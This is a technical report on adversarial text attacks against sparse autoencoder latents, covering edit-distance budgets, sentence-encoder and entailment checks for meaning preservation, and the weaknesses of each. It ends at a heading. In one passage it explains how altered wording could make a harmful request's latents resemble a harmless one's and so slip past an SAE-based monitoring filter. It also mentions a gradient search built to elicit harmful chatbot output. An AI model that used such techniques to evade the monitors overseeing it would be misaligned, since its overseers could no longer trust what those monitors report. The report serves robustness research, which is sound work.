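# Perturbation budgets and meaning-preservation constraints in text attacks on sparse autoencoder latents

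## What is a text attack on an interpretability tool, and what does its budget limit?

Interpretability research tries to describe what happens inside a trained AI model in terms that people can follow. A text attack on an interpretability tool tests such a description by altering the text that a language model reads, usually slightly, and comparing the tool's output before and after. If the description changes sharply while the meaning of the text stays the same, people who rely on it may be misled by incidental wording. This report covers attacks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to study large language models and hope to use for monitoring them. An attack's budget limits how much of the text may change. Experimenters often treat it as a limit on how much the meaning may change too, but it isn't one.

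### From text to latents

Before a language model reads a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and rewrites that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the model's internal activation, written h. Single entries of h seldom have a clear meaning. The usual explanation, given in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and called superposition, is that a model can represent more concepts than h has entries if the concepts overlap slightly, so each entry helps represent many concepts.

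An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, computes

z = φ(W h + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned offsets. Together they give a score to every entry of a large dictionary. The function φ sets most of the scores to zero, and the result is z, whose entries are called latents. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of h from the nonzero latents, called the active set. Training rewards a close approximation from few active latents. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) attacked SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

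Two versions of φ are common. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs, which gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training. JumpReLU leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

Under attack, a TopK latent can switch off even if its own score doesn't change. Suppose that k is 3 and that five latents score 9, 7, 5.0, 4.9 and 1. TopK keeps the first three. If a new word raises the fourth score to 5.1, the third latent drops out, although its score is still 5.0. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 4, the third latent would stay active regardless of the other scores. However, the number of active latents can change with JumpReLU. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the scores of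 JumpReLU SAEs that were meant to have 256 active latents, and at the two noisiest settings the number fell to 122 and 203.

A list of active latents explains nothing until the latents have labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes an automated procedure in which one language model writes a short label for a latent and a second model predicts, from the label alone, when the latent will be active. A label can score well on this sort of test and still be wrong in a way that matters. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score. Anyone who trusted that label would see the feature stay inactive on "please stop" and conclude that the tool was unstable, when the label was wrong.

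### Goal, constraints and search

Most methods for text attacks come from work on classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the rating to negative, with 100% confidence.

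*TextAttack* is a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four kinds of component: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation (a rule for proposing changes, such as swapping in synonyms) and a search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reduces these to three by grouping the transformation with the constraints, because together they determine which altered texts an attack may consider.

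- The goal fixes what counts as success. Against a classifier it is a wrong category. Against an SAE it may be a large change in the active set, or one chosen latent switched on or off.
- The constraints fix which altered texts are admissible. The budget is one of them. A meaning constraint, a test that the altered text must pass to count as meaning the same, is another.
- The search method is the procedure for finding an admissible text that meets the goal.

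For an SAE the whole attack fits on one line:

maximise d(z(x), z(x′)) over all x′ in S(x)

The original text is x and the altered text is x′. The language model turns x into an activation, and the encoder turns that activation into the latents z(x). The distance d measures how much two sets of latents differ. Li and colleagues use one minus the concept overlap ratio, which is the share of the k most active latents that two inputs have in common. The allowed set S(x) contains every text that stays within the budget and passes the meaning constraint, if there is one. The main attacks of Li and colleagues have no meaning constraint, only a budget of one token, counted by edit distance.

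The number of altered texts an attacker can choose from depends heavily on S(x). Yoo and colleagues note that a text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For ten words with five synonyms each, that is 60,466,175. If the attacker may change only one word, 50 remain. But if that one change may be to any token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a ten-token text has about a million altered versions, most of which no longer preserve the original meaning. A budget of one change can therefore allow a very narrow attack or a fairly wide one, depending on which substitutions are permitted.

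Nobody can try every text in a large set, so attackers use shortcuts. Li and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first built to make chatbots produce harmful output, which uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising tokens and then tests them. Because a shortcut may miss the worst case, the largest change found is a lower bound on the largest change possible within the allowed set. Li and colleagues expect that more computing power would have produced stronger attacks. Yoo and colleagues also use the term "search budget" for the number of times the attacker may query the model, which limits the attacker's effort but not the text.

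Their results on classifiers suggest that an attack's success depends more on the allowed set than on the search method, so a success rate reported without its allowed set is not very informative. They ran the same greedy search against BERT, a widely used language model, on Yelp reviews with three different allowed sets, and it succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% and 93.2% of the reviews. When they kept the first set and changed the search method instead, success ranged from 29.9%, for a method that changed words in random order, to 47.2%, for the most computationally demanding method.

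### What "small" means in pictures and in text

The idea of a small change came from image recognition, where it had a natural meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's classification of an image by moving each pixel value by .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

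They also explained why, using a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the total will raise it by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. A picture has many pixels, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large change inside the network.

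In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) applied the method to explanations, using maps that mark which pixels mattered for a network's decision. They looked for the pixel change that altered the map most without changing any pixel by more than ε or changing the network's answer. They called an interpretation fragile if such a change could make it substantially different. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) extended the definition to text. The attack on SAE latents has the same form, with z in place of the map.

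The idea of an invisible change does not carry over to text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A reader can see every swapped word and misspelling, so a text attack needs an explicit rule for what counts as a small change.

They group the rules into four families: the altered text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in characters, or give a reader no reason to suspect tampering. They illustrate each rule by breaking it in a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "compares" breaks the grammar but keeps the meaning. Writing "Am I gonna compare thee" also keeps the meaning but would make a reader of Shakespeare suspicious. A garbled version containing "5umm3r's" differs from the original in many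 characters, though most people could still read it. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning.

A word budget and a meaning constraint can't replace each other. The winter line would pass a budget of one word, even though it changes the meaning. A faithful paraphrase of the whole sonnet would far exceed that budget, but a meaning constraint should allow it.

In image attacks, one limit both kept the change small and preserved the correct answer. If a change to a picture of a panda is invisible, the changed picture still shows a panda. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that imperceptibility was never part of the definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake.

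### No answer key for latents

Attacks on text classifiers lack that guarantee and rely on an assumption instead. Yoo and colleagues explicitly assume that the altered text x′ has the same correct category as the original x. This assumption can fail even when the meaning is preserved. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* describes a hypothetical task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct category. A person can still check the assumption, for example by reading an altered film review and judging whether it is positive.

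Nobody can do the equivalent for latents, because no reader can tell from a sentence which of 131,000 latents should be active. As Chanin puts it, the "true features" of a language model are unknown. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example in which the source text is "Story highlights Tyka Nelson says her brother's favorite color was" and the paraphrase is "Tyka Nelson reveals that her brother's most cherished color was". One latent ranks 128th on the source and 205th on the paraphrase, so a TopK SAE with k = 128 would keep it on the first and drop it on the second. The ranks alone don't show whether this is an error, because the paraphrase has also lost "Story highlights", a stock phrase from news pages. If the latent tracks such phrases, dropping it is correct.

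Researchers know the true features in one setting, artificial data. SynthSAEBench generates activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check which ones an SAE has found. Results on this kind of data give little reason to trust latents without checking them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs, including JumpReLU, explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the known features. TopK did recover nearly all of them in one version of the test. Artificial data is of limited use for studying text attacks, however, because a random generator produces the activations and there is no sentence to alter.

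An attack on a classifier counts mistakes, while an attack on an SAE maximises d in the formula above, which measures change. Whether that change is a mistake depends on what happened to the meaning of the text, which d does not measure.

### Two kinds of failure

Li and colleagues assume that a "ground-truth" map exists from every text to the concepts it contains, though nobody can observe it. They consider two directions in which an SAE could depart from this map.

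In one case, the latents change even though the meaning stays the same. Labels then become hard to trust, because two people who say the same thing in different words would get different explanations. The attacker's problem is the maximisation given above.

In the other direction, the attacker minimises d so that the latents stay the same, or come to match those of an unrelated text, though the meaning differs. This direction is more worrying for monitoring, because a harmful request whose latents resemble those of a harmless one could get past a filter built on the SAE. Li and colleagues define the general problem as finding a text at least a certain edit distance from x whose latents are as close as possible to those of x. In their experiments, they pick an unrelated text y and search for an x′ that stays close to x in wording while its latents approach those of y.

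Edit distance can understate or overstate a change in meaning. Changing one token may alter the meaning, in which case a good tool should produce a large shift in the latents. A thorough paraphrase is many edits away from its original, so under the general form of the minimisation, an SAE that gave both texts the same latents would count as failing, even though its users want that result. Choosing an unrelated y avoids this second problem but requires a tight budget, because an attacker with no limit could type out y and the SAE would correctly produce a perfect match.

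## How is the size of a text change counted?

The budget for a text attack is often a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. This is usually called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein's 1966 paper. The units may be characters, words or tokens, so the same change can count as one edit in words and eight in characters.

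### Levenshtein distance step by step

The standard definition, which *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) uses for its attack, compares two sequences from the front.

- If one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both start with the same unit, remove it from both at no cost and carry on.
- If they start with different units, try three moves that cost 1 each: delete the first unit of the original, insert the first unit of the altered text, or replace one with the other. Work out the distance for what remains after each move and keep the smallest total.

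One of the attacks by Li and colleagues changed the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce". The two headlines differ only in their second word. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" takes one edit, while deleting "to" and inserting "mycelium", in either order, takes two. The distance in words is the smallest number of edits, which is 1.

The distance in characters is 8. The words "to" and "mycelium" share no letters, so the attacker has to replace two letters and insert six.

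As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, Levenshtein distance is a proper metric. It is zero only for identical texts, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two texts is never greater than the total distance through a third. Li and colleagues need the last property when they steer the latents of a text x towards those of an unrelated text y. If x and y are ten tokens apart and the altered text x′ is one token from x, then x′ is at least nine tokens from y, so similar wording can't explain a match between their latents.

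### Characters, words and tokens

The table sets the altered Colgate headline beside two hypothetical ones. All three start from "Colgate to cut workforce".

| Altered headline | Word edits | Share of words changed | Character edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colgate mycelium cut workforce | 1 | 25% | 8 | Nonsense |
| Colgate to expand workforce | 1 | 25% | 6 | Reversed |
| Colgate plans job cuts | 3 | 75% | 14 | Kept |

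The faithful paraphrase is the largest change in both words and characters, and the reversal is the smallest in characters. An experimenter who gradually tightened a character budget would therefore exclude the paraphrase first and the reversal last. Even a one-character budget allows a reversal, such as changing "hire" to "fire".

Token counts depend on how the model's software splits the text, and tokens often don't line up with words. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "cirrhogenic" to "Swedishrhogenic" by replacing a token that held only the start of the word. A reader sees one garbled word, which counts as one edit against the budget. Conversely, a single wrong letter may split a one-token word into several tokens, so that one character edit counts as three or four token edits.

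Smaller choices also affect the count. If a program splits text into words at white space, "cuts" and "cuts." are different words, so adding a full stop counts as one word edit. If it first converts all text to lower case, changes to capitals are not counted.

### Replacements, additions and shares

A count also depends on which operations it includes. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) define edit distance with an explicit list of permitted operations and point out that the distance is not symmetric if the list has deletions but no insertions. An attacker could then change "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate cut workforce" with one deletion but could not reverse the change.

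Many attacks on classifiers permit only substitutions. These can be counted with Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Hamming distance works well for synonym swaps but can't handle added text. Putting "Troubled" in front of the Colgate headline is one insertion in Levenshtein distance, but a position-by-position comparison would find a different word in every place because each word has shifted by one.

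Levenshtein distance counts an addition and a replacement equally, although only a replacement removes original text. A single added word can still withdraw a sentence's whole claim, as "hoax" would at the end of the Colgate headline. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues run n attacks that each replace one token and one attack that appends a token, and they report the average over these n + 1 trials. An attacker free to choose the position would do at least as well as this average, so it understates what a one-token budget allows.

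The examples so far use absolute budgets, which fix the number of edits, rather than relative budgets, which fix the edited share of the text. An absolute budget of one token allows a much larger change to a short text than to a long one. Li and colleagues use a one-token budget on news headlines of 5 to 10 tokens, where it is 10% to 20% of the text, and on sentences about art and science of 20 to 30 tokens, where it is 3% to 5%. If latents looked less stable on the headlines, the difference in length alone might be the reason.

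Relative budgets adjust for length but work poorly for both short and long texts. Ten per cent of a four-word headline is less than one word, so the experimenter must either round up or forbid every change. The film reviews that Huang and colleagues use average 231 words, and 10 per cent of that is 23 words, more than enough to turn a favourable review into a hostile one.

### How many texts a small budget admits

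With r replacements in a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible altered texts is

C(n, r) × (V − 1)^r

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n positions, and V − 1 is the number of new tokens available at each chosen position. Gemma 2, one of the model families that Li and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For a text of 15 tokens, one replacement gives 15 × 255,999 texts, or about 3.8 million. Two replacements give 105 × 255,999², or about 7 trillion.

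If each of the 15 tokens had five acceptable synonyms, 75 of the 3.8 million texts would preserve the original meaning, or about one in 51,000. A search that ignores meaning is unlikely to find one of them.

The number of texts within one edit also depends on which edits are allowed. Li and colleagues' definition of robustness includes insertions and deletions anywhere in the text, which would give about 7.9 million texts. Their experiments allow only replacing a token or adding one at the end, which gives about 4.1 million. Each trial also fixes the position in advance, leaving about 256,000 candidates.

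A budget of one character is far tighter. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) counted at most 33,742 texts within one character edit of a film-review sentence from SST-2, and at most 85,686 for a news item from AG News. An earlier method that allowed only swaps between neighbouring keys on an English keyboard had to check at most 206 texts for SST-2 and 722 for AG News.

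### Does edit distance track meaning?

Li and colleagues connect their token budget to meaning with an explicit assumption about the ground-truth map, namely that it is bi-Lipschitz:

L₁ · dₓ(x, x′) ≤ d_c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · dₓ(x, x′)

Here dₓ is the edit distance between two texts in tokens, d_c is the distance between their meanings, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants that must be the same for every pair of texts. The right-hand inequality limits how far a few edits can move the meaning, and the left-hand one requires many edits to move it at least some distance. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by observing that small changes to an input typically shift its overall meaning slightly and gradually.

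The left side of the inequality fails for an exact paraphrase. If two differently worded texts mean the same, d_c is zero while dₓ is at least 1, so no positive L₁ satisfies it. If "Colgate plans job cuts" instead differs slightly from the original in tone or emphasis, d_c is small but not zero, and a very small L₁ satisfies the inequality for this pair. But the ground-truth map then depends on wording as well as content, so an SAE whose latents changed under paraphrase might be tracking the map correctly, and the change could not count against it.

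The right side is easy to satisfy but places almost no limit on changes in meaning. Changing "cut" to "expand" is a single edit (assuming that each word is one token), so L₂ must be at least as large as the distance in meaning between a firm that dismisses workers and one that hires them. If meanings differ by at most 1 and this reversal scores 0.9, L₂ is at least 0.9. A one-token budget then ensures only that the meaning moves by no more than L₂, which doesn't exclude a reversal. The right side can be satisfied for any map with a maximum distance between meanings, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart and L₂ can be set to that maximum.

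Li and colleagues also describe edit distance as reflecting meaning "locally and proportionally", which suggests a weaker version of the claim that applies only to nearby texts. The Colgate headline is a difficult case for this version too. Replacing "cut" with "slash", "expand" or "mycelium" gives a distance of 1 each time, although the first keeps the meaning, the second reverses it and the third makes the sentence nonsensical. With a budget of one token, every altered text has the same edit distance from the original, so the distance can't show which ones keep the meaning. That requires a further check, such as comparing sentence embeddings or testing whether each text entails the other.

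### What edit budgets are good for

Morris and colleagues note that a maximum edit distance is useful when the attacker is willing to introduce misspellings. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacked language models that review scientific papers, found that character-level attacks changed less than 1% of the text, while attacks that swapped whole words changed about 7% to 14%. An automatic similarity score was above 0.97 for the character attacks and above 0.98 for the word attacks, so the larger edits did not score as greater changes in meaning.

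*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that models that write code cope moderately well with character-level changes and worst with word-level ones. It attributes this partly to the models' ability to correct small errors from context, and partly to the fact that word changes can alter what the code means. Since a model should respond when its instructions change, the second reason makes the poor result on word changes hard to interpret as a weakness. For latents, a test with a few typing errors would address a narrower question than a one-token attack, but its results would be easier to interpret.

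Edit distance also makes mathematical guarantees possible. Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply the right-hand side of the Lipschitz inequality to a classifier's scores, which engineers can control in training, instead of to meaning. They train classifiers so that one character edit shifts the correct category's lead over the runner-up by at most 1 point. If that lead is 2.6 points, it is still at least 0.6 after two edits, so no pair of edits can change the answer.

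Their most accurate AG News classifier classified 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. The method could prove that 38.8% of texts were classified correctly and would remain so after any single character edit. A strong attack left the classifier correct on 62.2%, and an exhaustive check of every text within one edit gave 62.1%. The proof therefore considerably understated the classifier's robustness, while the attack came very close to the true figure. The exhaustive check took too long to run for two edits, so the true figure is known only to lie between 13.9%, from the proof, and 46.5%, from the attack. An SAE experiment with a one-token budget is closer to the two-edit case, because running a large language model on millions of altered versions of each text takes a lot of compute.

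Guarantees of this kind come with lower accuracy. On SST-2, classifiers trained in the ordinary way were right on 86% to 89% of validation texts but had no provable robustness. Limiting the shift per edit reduced accuracy to between 63% and 67% and raised the provable share only to between 7% and 11%. In both datasets, the texts that passed were longer on average than those that failed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character probably changes the meaning less in a longer text, which is an argument for relative budgets.

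Their proof covers convolutional networks that read single characters, but not tokenizers or transformers, the type of network behind the models that SAEs are used to study. Huang and colleagues obtain guarantees for a transformer with a different method. Their program deletes most of the words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common answer. Two texts that differ in only a few words are often identical after the deletions, so how often each answer comes up can't differ by much between them. The guarantee is statistical, with 95% confidence.

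With at least 90% of the words deleted each time, accuracy on film reviews was 88% and the guarantee held for an average of 2.9 word edits, just over 1% of a typical review. For the median review, the guarantee still covered at least 600 trillion altered texts. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the average guaranteed distance from 0.3 to 4.3 words but reduced accuracy from 95% to 85%.

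Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. The substitution is reasonable for a long film review, whose verdict seldom depends on two or three words, but much less so for the latents of a short headline. An SAE guaranteed to keep the same latents under any one-word edit would have to give "Colgate to cut workforce" and "Colgate to expand workforce" the same latents, and so could not tell them apart.

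## How can a program check that meaning is preserved?

Edit distance is the same whether "slash", "expand" or "mycelium" replaces "cut" in the Colgate headline. A reader can easily tell which replacements preserve the meaning, but an attack may try thousands of altered texts per headline, so the experimenter needs a program to check them. Most such programs compute a score for each pair of original and altered texts and accept the pair if the score is above a threshold.

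If the check wrongly accepts "expand", which changes the meaning, the latents should change, and the test will count that correct response as fragility. If it wrongly rejects "slash", which preserves the meaning, the attacker loses a text that might have exposed a real weakness, and the latents may look more stable than they are.

### Comparing single words

The simplest check compares the new word with the one it replaces. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

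cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ordinary word vectors handle antonyms badly because words like "cheap" and "expensive" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors lie close together. In 2016, Mrkšić and colleagues published counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart.

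Counter-fitting doesn't solve the problem of words with several senses, because each spelling still has only one vector. "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", so a word check can accept "One man testify the ransom money to the other" as a version of "One man shows the ransom money to the other". A word check also can't accept "The meeting is on Monday" for "The meeting will take place on Monday", because "is" replaces three words and the check compares words one to one.

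### TextFooler's pipeline

The "testify" sentence comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that many later papers used as a baseline. TextFooler needs only the classifier's output probabilities and works through a text in five steps.

1. Rank the words by importance. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct category falls. If deleting "Perfect" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, "Perfect" scores 0.35. If the deletion flips the category, TextFooler adds the rise in the new category's probability. It leaves out very common words such as "the".
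2. Propose replacements. For the most important word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words in the counter-fitted space, all with a cosine above 0.7.
3. Filter by part of speech, so that a verb can replace only a verb.
4. Filter by sentence similarity. TextFooler inserts each candidate, turns the old and new sentences into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and keeps the candidate if their cosine is above a minimum, ε.
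5. Stop or continue. If any remaining candidate flips the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct category and moves on to the next word.

An attack on latents could use the same steps with the distance d in place of the category's probability. It would need a different stopping rule, since latents have no single prediction to flip.

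The thresholds are not fully settled. Jin and colleagues chose 50 and 0.7 by trial to balance variety and similarity, and they give no value for ε. Morris and colleagues list TextFooler's word threshold as 0.5 rather than 0.7, so two experiments that report results for "TextFooler" may have allowed different texts.

The paper is also inconsistent about what step 4 compares. The prose compares each candidate sentence with the original, while the pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. In the pseudocode version, small changes can add up. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Three such steps in the same direction make an angle of about 78 degrees, so the final text's cosine with the original is only 0.22 even though every step passed.

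The sentence filter blocked few attacks. On one-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with the filter and to 6.2% without it. The filter did remove some nonsense. In a description of "expressive" faces, it led the attack to replace that word with "affective" instead of "diction". But Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

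### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a text into one vector, so it can compare texts of different lengths. The vector mainly reflects the topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mostly on topic and ignores negation. Two sentences that make opposite claims about the same thing can therefore get a very high similarity score.

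*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a program that used a sentence encoder to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program accepted any pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it, and it accepted all 71.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested another encoder on pairs of answers to factual questions. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) altered one long sentence about Fulbright grants. The table shows scores from all three.

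| Encoder | Pair | Same meaning? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text | "Withhold the study drug…" and "Administer the study drug…" | No | 0.96 |
| sentence-t5-large | *The Origin of Species* "was written by Charles Darwin" and "…by Alfred Wallace" (average of 1,000 such pairs) | No | 0.91 |
| sentence-t5-large | "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" (average of 1,000 such pairs) | Yes, as answers | 0.36 |
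| SONAR | Funding "may be available", and the same sentence negated | No | 0.98 |
| SONAR | Funding "may be available" and "may very well be available" | Nearly | 0.96 |

No threshold on sentence-t5-large scores can sort the two kinds of pairs correctly, because the wrong answers score far above the right ones. Hoche and colleagues built the pairs to expose this weakness, so the averages don't measure error rates on ordinary text, but an attacker also looks for such pairs.

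The program that Frias audited handled weakened obligations and changed quantities worse than negations. He measured how often a faithful rewrite scored above one that changed the meaning, where 50% is chance. On texts written separately from his main set, the figure was 44% for negations, 13% when an obligation was weakened (from "must" to "should", for example) and 7% when a quantity or unit changed. Changing a number leaves nearly every word in place, while a faithful rewrite often replaces most of them, so the text with the wrong number gets the higher score.

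These figures are less of a concern for attacks that swap single words, because swapping in an antonym leaves as many words unchanged as swapping in a synonym. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of his nine encoder set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The program's own encoder performed near chance in these matched tests. Frias used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator's labels, but *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that only some encoders distinguish the same meaning from a different one.

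Training a sentence encoder on suitable examples can make it much better at detecting changes in meaning. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, tested a standard encoder on correct and negated definitions. It scored 0.470 at telling them apart, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After training on synonyms, definitions and deliberately wrong near-matches, it scored 0.980. That result covers dictionary definitions, and the encoder may do less well on errors unlike those in its training data.

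### Why a threshold has no fixed meaning

Suppose that an encoder just averages one vector per word, and that the vectors of different words have equal length and lie at right angles. Replacing r words in a text of n different words with new ones then gives a cosine of

(n − r) / n

With this encoder, changing one word gives a similarity score of 0.80 for a five-word headline and 0.995 for a 200-word review, even if the change reverses the meaning. A threshold of 0.9 therefore only limits changes to 10% of the words.

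Real encoders also take account of word order and context, but TextFooler's results come close to this simple model. Jin and colleagues could predict average similarity from the average share of words changed with an r² of 0.94 across their classification datasets and 0.97 across their entailment datasets, where 1 is a perfect fit. They took this as a sign that both measures were useful. It also suggests that, at least on average, the similarity score added little to simply counting the changed words.

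Shorter sentences had lower similarity scores even when the share of changed words was similar. In attacks on BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences of about 20 words, and the average similarity was 0.65. In sentences of about eight words from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, it changed 18.5% of the words, and the average was 0.45. A threshold of 0.6 would accept the typical altered review and reject the typical altered caption. Jin and colleagues found the score more stable above ten words, which is a problem for tests on headlines of 5 to 10 tokens like those of Li and colleagues.

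Thresholds don't carry over between encoders either. If an encoder's vectors all cluster in one part of the space, even unrelated texts score high. Further training can also change a single encoder's scores. After Hoche and colleagues trained sentence-t5-large to compare answers, the average for the Darwin and Wallace type of pair fell from 0.91 to 0.45, and the average for the Paris type rose from 0.36 to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the Paris average would fail before training and pass afterward, while the Darwin and Wallace average would pass before and fail afterward.

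A threshold fitted to one writer's texts can work poorly on another's. Frias built an improved check that combined cosine with word overlap, fitted it on one set of texts and tested it unchanged on two sets from different writing sessions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was 75% on one test set and 53% on the other, where faithful rewrites varied much more in how many words they kept.

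### Testing entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. An entailment model takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses the entailment probability as its score because a lack of contradiction doesn't show that two texts agree.

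A meaning check has to run the model in both directions and pass two texts only if each entails the other. "A girl is running" entails "A kid is running", but the reverse doesn't hold because the kid may be a boy. Testing only whether the original text entails the altered one would let an attacker remove details, and testing only the reverse would let an attacker add them.

This test penalizes added detail. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the year of publication. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was 0.29. They count this as a failure because both answers give the same fact. For latents, a low score seems more appropriate, since an added date could legitimately activate other latents. But the model also averaged 0.27 on pairs like "The capital of France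 is Paris" and "Paris", where the longer text only restates the question.

Entailment models can also miss what a text implies but doesn't state. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports that most standard training sets contain few implied entailments and that models trained on them don't generalise well to such cases. A check that uses such a model may reject a paraphrase that states what the original only implies.

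Wrong acceptances are harder to anticipate. Frias cites earlier work showing that standard entailment datasets contain so little negation that a model can ignore it and still score well. Such a model would accept "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" as entailing each other. When Frias replaced the cosine check with an entailment model, the model's score for ranking faithful rewrites above unfaithful ones was 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71) on a separately written set. On this evidence, the model might be somewhat useful or no better than guessing.

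An entailment model is a classifier that an attacker can fool. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI, an entailment dataset, from 89.4% to 4.0%. Some of the altered sentences changed the correct answer, as when "kid" became "girl", so the true drop in accuracy was smaller.

### Grammar and fluency

Grammar checkers and perplexity limits are often used with meaning checks, but they only test whether a text is well formed. LanguageTool, the checker that Morris and colleagues used, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on rare word sequences. An attack can require that the altered text contain no more errors than the original. LanguageTool found added errors in half of TextFooler's outputs, so this requirement would have excluded many of them. It would still accept "Colgate to expand workforce", which is good headline English, and it would reject "The boys is running" as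 a rewrite of "The boys are running", although the meaning is the same.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability of pᵢ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Low perplexity means that the model assigned fairly high probabilities to the tokens. Like cosine similarity, perplexity depends on the length of the text. If an attacker replaces a token of probability 1/10 with one of probability 1/10,000 and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity doubles in a ten-token text but rises by only 3.5% in a 200-token text.

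Some attacks apply the limit to the new word alone. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) accepts a word only if a language model gives it a probability above 0.005 in that position and the sentence similarity is above 0.7. The probability limit accepts "The soup was cold" for "The soup was hot", because "cold" is also likely there. It may well reject "She felt doleful" for "She felt sad", because "doleful" is rare.

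Liu and colleagues also report results for TextFooler with an added language-model constraint. On Yelp reviews, the constraint made the texts much more fluent, cutting average perplexity from 163 to 90, but it barely raised their average sentence similarity to the originals, from 0.70 to 0.73 by the encoder's measure. The attack success rate fell from 77% to 34%.

### Asking a language model

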